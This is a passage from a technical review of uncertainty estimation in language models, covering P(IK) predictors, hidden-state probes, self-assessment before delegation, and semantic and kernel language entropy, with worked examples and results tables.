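| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, the predictor was very well calibrated and ranked questions well by how likely the model was to answer them correctly. On other tasks it was mostly underconfident, but how it failed varied by task.

The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems well, but its scores were poorly calibrated. The ranking was probably good because the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the question. A predictor that gives lower scores to longer and more complicated problems, such as multiplying three-digit numbers rather than adding one-digit numbers, will put most of them in the right order. But trivia questions contain no information about how often this model adds two-digit numbers correctly, so the predictor could not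 learn what score each problem should get. Training on arithmetic supplied those success rates.

On LAMBADA, the trivia predictor did poorly on both ranking and calibration. It gave low scores to nearly all the passages, and its ranking was only a little better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always predicting 0.5. If every score had been exactly zero, a Brier score of 0.431 would mean that the model knew 43% of the answers. Rescaling might have fixed the arithmetic scores, but it would not have fixed these because they barely separated the passages the model could complete from the ones it couldn't.

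GSM8K is the best test of whether training on a wider range of tasks helps with a new one. AUROC rose from 0.624 for the predictor trained only on trivia to 0.752 for the one trained on four tasks, although none of the added tasks contained word problems. Calibration also improved, but the trivia predictor was mostly underconfident, while the four-task predictor was overconfident. A user could not have told from the other results whether to adjust the score up or down.

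Larger models were generally better at applying what they had learned from trivia to arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. But on LAMBADA and Python, training on the task helped much more than size did, even at 52 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that P(IK) generalises only partially.

### Adding an article or a hint

A model's chance of answering correctly also depends on what else is in the prompt. None of the trivia training questions came with supporting material, so the researchers could test whether adding it would change P(IK) even though the model had not been trained on such prompts.

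One example in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* is the obscure question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18% for the question alone and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before it. The article's first sentence gives the founding date.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* also measured P(IK) across TriviaQA with each question's relevant Wikipedia articles added to the prompt, cutting very long articles to 7,000 tokens. The average P(IK) rose, and it rose more for short articles than for long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text. The predictor was therefore not simply recognising famous subjects in the question.

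Kadavath and colleagues compared a relevant article with no article, so P(IK) might have risen for any text on the same subject, even one that didn't contain the answer. They also didn't report how often the model answered correctly once it had the article, so although P(IK) moved in the right direction, we can't tell whether 78% was accurate.

A second experiment, on GSM8K, addresses the first gap. After each problem, the researchers added a hint made from a worked solution. In their example, four pupils collect points towards a class trip, and the hint shows how to calculate each pupil's total and then how many points the class still needs. A complete hint includes the final answer, so the model only has to copy it, but if the hint is cut off partway, the model has to finish the calculation.

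They cut good hints off at different points, and P(IK) generally rose as the hint included more of the solution. They also compared good hints with "bad" and "distracting" ones. Bad hints were solutions written by the 52-billion-parameter model that ended in a wrong answer, and distracting hints were solutions to a different problem.

Good hints produced higher scores than bad ones, and distracting hints lowered the score, so extra text alone was not enough to raise it. Bad hints still misled the predictor to some extent. This resembles the difficulty with P(True), because the same model wrote these hints, so their errors were plausible by its own estimates. Users often include mistaken information with a question, and a predictor whose score rises somewhat in response to a confident but wrong solution will overestimate the chance of success in those cases.

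The predictor trained on four tasks responded to hints more consistently than the one trained only on trivia, particularly when the hints were incomplete. Kadavath and colleagues took the article and hint results together as a sign that models use facts learned in training and facts in the prompt in related ways. The LAMBADA result suggests a limit to this. The trivia predictor gave almost all LAMBADA passages low scores, even though the missing word in the paper's printed examples is a name that appears earlier in the text. The predictor seems to have recognised useful context when that context came with a familiar kind of question.

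### Reading the estimate from an unchanged model

Training only a small classifier on the model's hidden states takes less compute. Because the model itself doesn't change, this also shows more clearly whether it already contained the information.

Farquhar and colleagues used a method of this kind, inspired by P(IK), as a comparison for semantic entropy. They call it embedding regression. It is a logistic regression that takes the model's final hidden state $h$ and predicts whether the model answered the question correctly:

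$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, there are 4,097 values to fit, compared with 52 billion in the largest P(IK) predictor.

The method still needs labelled answers. Farquhar and colleagues object that a trained classifier relies on new questions following the same patterns as its training examples, which they often don't, and that people can't label errors they fail to recognise. In their tests, embedding regression performed worse when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on another, much as P(IK) did in 2022.

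Later work shows more precisely what carries over. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested an even simpler probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer once at temperature 0 and sorted the hidden states by whether the answer was right. They then averaged each group. If $\mu_{\text{true}}$ is the average for the right answers and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ the average for the wrong ones, the probe's direction is

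$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

and the score of a new question with hidden state $h$ is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the average was (2, 1) for right answers and (0, 1) for wrong answers. The direction from the wrong average to the right one would be (2, 0), and the midpoint would be (1, 1). A question with hidden state (1.5, 3) would be 0.5 from the midpoint along that direction, so it would score 0.5, slightly on the "right" side, and its second number would not affect the score.

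The probe has no weights to optimise, and fitting it takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor once the hidden states are available. It worked fairly well when fitted on as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from the full set of 48,540. Hidden states from the early layers were of little use, and performance levelled off around the middle of each model.

The researchers chose the best layer for each model on trivia questions, trained the probe on trivia and then tested it on five other sets of questions. They compared it with a predictor that never sees the model's hidden states. This one is a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model, and it learns from the same right and wrong labels. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models:

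| Questions | Hidden-state probe | Question-text predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals by country | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the predictor that used only the question's text beat the probe, which used the model's hidden states, for five of the six models. When the subject changed to cities and birth years, the probe kept most of its ranking ability, while the text predictor lost much of its own. On sums, the text predictor was at chance or below it.

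The models' stated confidence usually predicted success less well than the probe did, with some exceptions. When asked to give its chance of success as a percentage before answering simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B achieved an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

As with P(IK) on arithmetic, the ranking of questions carried over to new subjects better than the score values did. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also set a cut-off on the trivia scores and used it to predict whether the model would answer other questions correctly. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but the cut-off classified them with an accuracy of only 0.50. A probe and cut-off trained on city questions reached 0.77. Llama 3.3 70B had the same problem on simple sums, where accuracy was 0.52 with the trivia cut-off and 0.94 with one trained on sums. Declining questions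 below a fixed score therefore requires labelled examples from the new subject, even if the scores rank its questions well.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the trivia probe could hardly rank the problems at all, and more training questions didn't help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning in separate ways. The division can't simply be between words and numbers, because the results on simple sums were good. Another possibility is that the difficulty of a sum is apparent from the question, while success on a word problem depends on several steps of working that the model has not yet carried out. Some information is available before the model answers, since probes trained on GSM8K itself classified its problems with an accuracy of about 0.65 to 0.67, but that is still weak. The fully fine-tuned P(IK) predictor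 also transferred poorly from trivia to GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.624.

How well a probe transfers also depends on its training questions. Probes trained on one narrow subject often learned almost unrelated directions, except for cities and notable people. They had probably picked up features of their own question sets that happened to correlate with correct answers. The direction learned from trivia transferred best, most likely because trivia covers many subjects. This fits the 2022 finding that training on a wider range of tasks improved P(IK) on GSM8K.

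Some of the models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest scores, below those the models answered incorrectly. On the birth-year questions, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, not 1892 as the model answered. The score therefore reflects confidence more than correctness, and a well-known name can raise it even when the model has the date wrong.

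The probe's input reflects the whole prompt, but its score may not depend on the relevant part. Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied this with models that answer questions about images. They trained a small neural network to predict P(IK) from the frozen model's hidden state at the last prompt token, using 20,000 questions from one collection, and tested it on that collection and six others. Averaged over five models, it had an AUROC of 0.766 and a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.557 and 0.380 for P(True).

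Such a network could learn to rely on the wording of the question and ignore the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore gave the model each training question a second time with the image replaced by a black rectangle. For questions that the model had answered correctly, they penalised the network unless its score was higher with the real image by a set margin. After training, the network needs only the real image. The average AUROC rose to 0.786 and the calibration error fell to 0.071. Here the network was trained directly to depend on context, whereas in the 2022 experiments the scores responded to articles and hints without any training to do so.

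### Training the model to assess itself without harming it

Training a probe on a frozen model can't damage the model, but the probe may miss information that further training could bring out. Fine-tuning the model might give better estimates but make the model worse at answering. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They point out that the 2022 work on P(IK) did not compare how well the models solved problems before and after training.

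In this set-up, the model reads a question and writes a decision to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. This returns to the idea, set aside in 2022, of having the model give its estimate in words, but the model now chooses between two options instead of giving a percentage.

To decide which questions a model can solve, they sampled five answers to each. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right. Science questions were multiple choice, which makes guessing easier, so three of the five had to be right. The mathematics rule is generous, because a model that solves a problem only 20% of the time has about a 67% chance ($1 - 0.8^5$) of getting at least one of five answers right. The 2022 rule would normally class that problem as unknown.

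Prompting alone did not lead models to make good decisions about which problems to attempt. Yang and colleagues tested it on open models and on models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families. Every model chose to attempt more mathematics problems than it got right, and some chose to attempt nearly all of them.

Six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the bare labels, kept on average only 34% of their original accuracy in mathematics and 20% in science. Over three passes through the science data, the decisions of one of them, Qwen3-4B, agreed more and more with the labels from before training, but less and less with labels made by testing it again. This was because it had learned which questions the original model could solve, but could no longer solve many of them itself.

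Models that learned to write an explanation before the decision kept between 83% and 91% of their accuracy on average. The best results came from reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 explanations and decisions for each question and received a reward of +1 for each decision that matched the label and −1 for each that did not. The model's problem-solving accuracy was about 101% of the original level in mathematics and 102% in science.

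A model can't learn from a response it hardly ever gives, a problem this method shared with Wang and colleagues' training of stated confidence. If all 16 decisions are "solve", they all receive the same reward, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one over another. Yang and colleagues started training on questions where the model's decisions were mixed before moving on to the full set. Without this first stage, Qwen3-8B chose to solve 484 of 490 test problems.

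They scored the decisions with macro-F1. For each of the two decisions, F1 combines the share of those decisions that were right with the share of the relevant questions that received that decision, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Always choosing to solve would earn Qwen3-4B a score of 0.43 in mathematics. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, including versions of supervised training meant to do less damage:

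| Method | Macro-F1, mathematics | Accuracy kept, mathematics | Macro-F1, science | Accuracy kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.53 | 100% | 0.46 | 100% |
| Supervised training with a tuned learning rate | 0.64 | 72% | 0.58 | 85% |
| Supervised training of a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.73 | 99% | 0.51 | 100% |
| Classifier on frozen hidden states | 0.70 | 100% | 0.55 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 100% | 0.66 | 101% |

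The frozen classifier reads only the question, like the probes of 2025. In mathematics it scored 0.70 for this model and 0.71 for Qwen3-4B, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. In science, reinforcement learning scored about 0.11 higher for both models. A frozen classifier therefore recovers much of the available signal with little compute, but reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, gave clearly better decisions in these tests. It also lets the model write some reasoning before it decides, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

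A model could earn some of its score in mathematics by recognising where a problem comes from. The test combined 300 GSM8K problems, 100 competition problems from MATH500 and 90 harder ones from the AIME competition, so a model could do well by recognising the style of each source and delegating most of the AIME problems. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, keeping the number delegated from each source the same. Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to an average of 0.70. Random decisions at about the right overall rate scored 0.47, so recognising the source could account for most of the gain over chance. The remaining 0.10 reflects an ability to tell solvable from unsolvable problems within a source. Across six models, this difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

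The learned decisions transferred to new tasks to varying degrees. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's macro-F1 on 722 programming problems from 0.36 to 0.64. But Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics and tested on science, scored 0.51, about the same as random decisions. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, the same model chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the decisions reflected the particular model's abilities or only the general difficulty of the problems. Kadavath and colleagues had tested the same thing for P(IK) by comparing two models.

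Deciding before answering takes less computation than sampling several answers, but it isn't always more accurate. For Qwen3-4B, the trained decisions scored 0.80 in mathematics, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy computed from five answers. In science, the trained decisions scored 0.64 and semantic entropy scored 0.75. The trained model wrote about 151 tokens per mathematics problem to reach its decision, while semantic entropy needed five complete solutions.

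Yang and colleagues then used the decisions to divide mathematics problems between Qwen3-4B and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Alone, Qwen3-4B got 69% of the problems right and Qwen3-235B got 86%. When Qwen3-4B selected 73 of the 490 problems to delegate, the pair got 80% right. Delegating 73 problems at random gave 72%.

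## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement among sampled answers

Training P(IK) requires graded answers, and P(True) was well calibrated in the 2022 tests only when the prompt contained graded examples. Asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers differ requires neither grading nor a trained predictor. The difference is usually measured by entropy, the information-theory measure of how unpredictable a random outcome is.

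### Entropy over exact wording

An answer with probability $p$ has a "surprise" of $-\ln p$. This is 0 for an answer that is certain, 0.69 for one with probability 0.5 and 2.30 for one with probability 0.1. Entropy is the average surprise of the answers a model gives, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Take the earlier example of a model asked for the capital of Australia, which gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, "Canberra" 0.3 and "Melbourne" 0.1. Its entropy is

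$$0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.90$$

A model that gave "Canberra" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would have an entropy of 0.11.

A real model can produce a vast number of different answers, so researchers estimate the average from a sample. For $N$ answers $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(N)}$ to a question $x$, the estimate is

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln P(s^{(n)} \mid x)$$

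where the probability of each answer is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers later called this kind of measure naive entropy, because it treats every difference in wording as a different answer.

Kadavath and colleagues tested entropy in 2022, on the idea that made-up answers vary and remembered ones don't. They drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1. On trivia, the 52-billion-parameter model had a lower average entropy on the questions it got right than on those it got wrong. On the HumanEval programming problems, its programs passed the tests more often when the entropy was low. But the AUROC of naive entropy on HumanEval fell as the models grew, because the larger models often wrote several different working programs for one problem, which raised the entropy. The researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer, especially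 for larger models.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested putting 30 sampled answers into a single prompt and measuring the model's loss on the whole text. Repeated answers are easy to predict, so a low loss should indicate agreement. This loss separated known from unknown trivia questions, but it too got worse with model size on HumanEval.

### Paraphrases and length

Different wordings cause the same trouble in ordinary questions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrated this with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?":

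| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Naive entropy is the same in both cases, although the second model assigns 90% probability to answers meaning Paris. If we add the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" before computing the entropy, the entropy drops to 0.33. Semantic entropy applies this second calculation to sampled answers.

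Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction includes refineries and power plants. All the sampled answers were the industrial sector, phrased differently. Naive entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

Length is a separate problem. Each extra token multiplies the probability of an answer by a number below one, so long answers look surprising merely because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.33 and a ten-token answer 0.11. The longer answer contributes twice as much surprise (2.23 against 1.12), though the model was equally sure at every step. The common remedy is length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them:

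$$\tilde P(s \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. Both answers in the example then score 0.8.

Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Normalising means assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which can be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the right answer to a trivia question is usually short, so a long answer may be more doubtful. In their tests of naive entropy, normalising made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a given passage with both short and longer answers, and none on trivia. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, computed semantic entropy with and without normalisation on three models and could not tell which was better.

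### Sampling, grouping and computing the entropy

The procedure has three steps, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues revised in 2024.

The 2024 version draws ten answers at temperature 1, with two limits on which tokens can be sampled. Top-K sampling keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each position, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. These limits remove unlikely and often garbled answers, but they also change what the entropy measures. In the Australian example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" already add up to 0.9, so the model would never answer "Melbourne", and the entropy of its answers would be 0.64 instead of 0.90.

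The researchers also sample one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best guess. They grade this answer and test whether the entropy of the other ten predicts the grade.

Sampling works best at a temperature high enough to show the model's alternative answers but low enough that the answers make sense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 on both trivia and CoQA, using OPT, a family of base models. At 1.5, many of the CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage. Farquhar and colleagues, who used chat models, did not find the method very sensitive to the sampling details. This may be because chat models produce sensible answers over a wider range of temperatures, though neither paper tested this. Kuhn and colleagues also tried sampling up to 20 answers on CoQA and found no significant gain beyond ten.

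A program then groups the answers by meaning. It puts the first answer in its own group and compares each later answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the program adds the later one to that group. If an answer matches no existing group, the program puts it in a new one.

The program compares answers in the context of the question. "Paris" alone isn't a statement, so it can't entail anything, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Checking one member per group is enough because if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. For ten answers, the program compares nine pairs if they all agree and 45 if they all differ. Each pair takes two entailment checks, one in each direction.

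**Computing the entropy.** The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every meaning, let alone every wording, so the method has to estimate the sum from the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues do this in two ways. Their main estimator adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group $C_i$ and divides by the total:

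$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s \in C_j} \tilde P(s \mid x)}$$

The discrete estimator ignores token probabilities and uses the share of answers in each group, so that $P(C_i \mid x) \approx |C_i|/10$.

Suppose that seven of the ten answers mean one thing, two mean another and one means a third. The discrete estimate is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

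Other splits give these values:

| How the ten answers divide | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| all ten agree | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| all ten differ | 2.30 |

The scale runs from 0 to $\ln 10$, so the result is not a probability of being right, and it doesn't always follow the model's chance of success. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings score lower than ten split 7, 2 and 1. Yet the second split has a clear favourite, while in the first neither meaning can be right more than half the time. Researchers therefore test whether entropy ranks questions usefully. Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over the Brier score because a calibrated probability would require the total probability of every way of stating the correct answer, which nobody can compute for free text.

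The main estimator can give a different result from the same ten answers. Suppose the seven agreeing answers each have a length-normalised probability of 0.8, the pair 0.5 each and the last one 0.4. The group totals are 5.6, 1.0 and 0.4. A total of 5.6 can't be a probability, so the estimator divides each total by their sum, 7, to get 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. The entropy is then 0.62 instead of 0.80, because the model also assigned higher probability to the wording of the common answer. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two estimators performed about equally well.

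The 2023 paper instead took the unweighted average of $-\ln P(C_i \mid x)$ over the groups, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For the second Paris example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 1.20, whereas the true entropy is 0.33. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, so entropy scores from the two papers are not comparable.

Counting the groups is a cruder alternative. In the 2023 tests, the largest OPT model's ten answers to a trivia question had 1.89 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count predicted errors fairly well, though less well than the entropy.

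### Meanings that the sample misses

Ten answers may not include every meaning a model could produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that missing meanings bias the discrete estimator downwards. If the frequencies of the meanings follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often and so on, then ten samples miss at least one meaning on average when there are more than four.

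To measure the bias, they used the token-probability estimator with 100 samples as a stand-in for the true entropy. They then computed the discrete estimate from ten samples for five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to 15 reference answers, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04. This is a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4 nats, for an estimate that cannot exceed 2.30. On HotpotQA, whose questions have a single right answer, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68. Lowering every score by the same amount would not change the ranking of questions, but the ceiling of 2.30 affects only questions with many possible meanings, so it squeezes together the scores of those about which the model is most uncertain.

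Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited catch. Their solution is to look at the species that turned up only once, since many of these suggest that others are still missing. If $f_1$ of the $n$ answers are alone in their groups, the share of the distribution that the sample covers is roughly

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The correction shrinks each group's share by this factor and gives extra weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

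$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

For the 7, 2 and 1 split, one answer matches no other, so $\hat C$ is 0.9. The shares become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

The formula fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of meanings from the entailment probabilities between the answers. Their combined estimator cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. It also flagged wrong answers better than the entropy estimators that use only counts.

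### Deciding whether two answers match

The grouping step depends on a program that judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on MNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs. The model classifies the relation between two texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program combines the question with each answer and counts two answers as a match only if the model finds entailment in both directions.

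A general-purpose chat model can also judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers and asked whether one semantically entails the other, using the same three labels. They preferred it for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

Both judges make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two question sets, and DeBERTa matched their labels 92.7% of the time on trivia and about 95% on CoQA. Its accuracy was only 61% in a check of 100 CoQA judgements on answers sampled at temperature 1.5, which made little sense.

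These errors change the entropy. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the program wrongly splits off one of them, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, the same as if one answer in ten really did differ. At 93% accuracy per pair, the program would make all nine comparisons correctly only about half the time if its errors were independent. The actual rate should be higher, since many sampled answers are identical or nearly so and those pairs are easy to compare. Still, a small positive entropy may come from the program's errors rather than from differences in the model's answers.

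Wrongly merging two groups has the opposite effect and is more dangerous. In the Sotorasib example, the right and wrong answers differ by one letter (G12C and G12D). If ten answers split evenly between them and the judge overlooked the difference, the entropy would fall from 0.69 to 0, and a confabulation would be mistaken for a consistent answer.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the method failed although the judge applied its rule correctly. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. One of the three printed answers gave the year, 1998, and the other two gave the date, 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the judge put them in separate groups and the method predicted a confabulation. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three answers. Naive entropy correctly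 predicted no confabulation. The answers were compatible, and most people asking the question would have accepted either. The difference between a year and an exact date could matter to someone drafting a contract, however, so no fixed rule for matching answers suits every use.

A looser rule would have grouped the year and the date together. For short factual claims, where they used DeBERTa, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They used this rule because DeBERTa tended to miss some real matches.

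But the looser relation isn't transitive, so the entropy can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a model answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "March 1998". If "1998" comes first, the other two match it and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it, but "March 1998" contradicts it and starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule has a milder form of this problem, because the classifier makes mistakes and so isn't perfectly transitive. They inspected the groups and found that the problem made no noticeable difference.

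Ciosek and colleagues found two bugs in the 2024 software and fixed them before running their own tests. The software occasionally put two identical answers in different groups, because DeBERTa did not always classify a text as entailing itself. The probabilities of the sampled answers also sometimes added up to more than one, because the software did not store the probability of the special token that ends an answer.

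### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

Semantic entropy places two answers either in the same group or in different groups, ignoring how similar the groups are. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house".

The problem gets worse with longer answers, which have more details that can differ. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged 4.1 words on five sets of questions, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On one of those sets, answer length had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of groups. Discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 for every question whose answers all form separate groups, so it can't rank those questions.

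Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with a matrix of similarities. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the pair's weight $W$ for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so $W$ runs from 0 when the answers contradict each other to 2 when they mean the same thing. The weights form a network in which similar answers have strong links.

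The method then applies a heat kernel, which works as if heat were placed on one answer and allowed to spread along the links for a time $t$. In matrix form this is $e^{-t(D-W)}$, where $W$ now stands for the whole matrix of weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each answer's links. After rescaling so that the diagonal adds up to 1, the result is a matrix $K$, and its von Neumann entropy, a measure borrowed from quantum physics, is the score:

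$$KLE(x) = -\mathrm{Tr}[K\ln K] = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. They take the place of the group probabilities in the formula for semantic entropy.

With only two answers, the calculation is short. If their similarity after the heat step is $r$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1+r}{2},\ \frac{1-r}{2}$$

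and $r$ works out as $\tanh(tW)$. With $t = 0.5$, the possible relations give these scores:

| Relation between the two answers | $W$ | $r$ | Kernel language entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0 |
| One entails the other, neutral in reverse | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

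The BSkyB answers, a year and a date in that year, belong in the second row. Semantic entropy scores them like a contradiction, while kernel language entropy scores them closer to agreement. In the first row, two answers with the same meaning still score 0.37. This nonzero score disappears with more samples because the links reinforce one another, and ten agreeing answers score almost exactly 0.

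This method adds a setting, $t$. If $t$ is too large, heat spreads everywhere and the entropy collapses towards 0 even for answers with weak links. Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ in one of two ways, which worked about equally well. They either use labelled questions, or they plot how the entropy falls as they add links to an artificial network and avoid values of $t$ at which it collapses too soon.

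Nikitin and colleagues also prove that semantic entropy is a special case of kernel language entropy. For the 7, 2 and 1 split, let $K$ be a ten-by-ten matrix with 0.1 in every cell where the two answers share a group and 0 elsewhere. The matrix has three square blocks, and its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its von Neumann entropy is 0.80, the same as the semantic entropy. Other matrices can represent relations between answers that groups can't, and kernel language entropy predicted errors better than semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of model and question set they tested.

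For ten answers, the matrix calculation takes on the order of a thousand basic operations, which is trivial next to running a language model. Nguyen and colleagues object that it is impractical at scale because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of answers. A more relevant drawback is that the method always compares all 45 pairs of answers, while grouping can stop after nine comparisons when the answers agree.

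Nguyen and colleagues drop the matrix as well as the groups. Their score, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, adds up each answer's similarities to all the sampled answers:

$$SNNE(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\Big(\frac{f(a^i, a^j)}{\tau}\Big)$$

The function $f$ measures how similar answers $a^i$ and $a^j$ are. It can be word overlap, the output of an entailment model, or the closeness of the two answers' embedding vectors. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest answers dominate the sum. With a smaller $\tau$, an answer with one near neighbour scores almost as well as an answer with several, and a stray answer has little effect on the other scores.

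Suppose a model gives ten answers with different meanings to each of two questions. Every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9 on the first question and 0.1 on the second. With $\tau = 1$ and a similarity of 1 between an answer and itself, the scores are −3.21 and −2.54. The first question's lower score correctly indicates less uncertainty, whereas discrete semantic entropy would be 2.30 for both questions. The scores are negative because the sum inside the logarithm is not a probability, so only their order matters.

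Semantic entropy is a special case here too, when the inner sum is the share of all answers that belong to the same group as $a^i$. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, seven answers contribute $\ln 0.7$, two contribute $\ln 0.2$ and one contributes $\ln 0.1$, and the negated average is again 0.80. A second version weights each answer by its length-normalised probability instead of $1/n$, as the main estimator of semantic entropy does.

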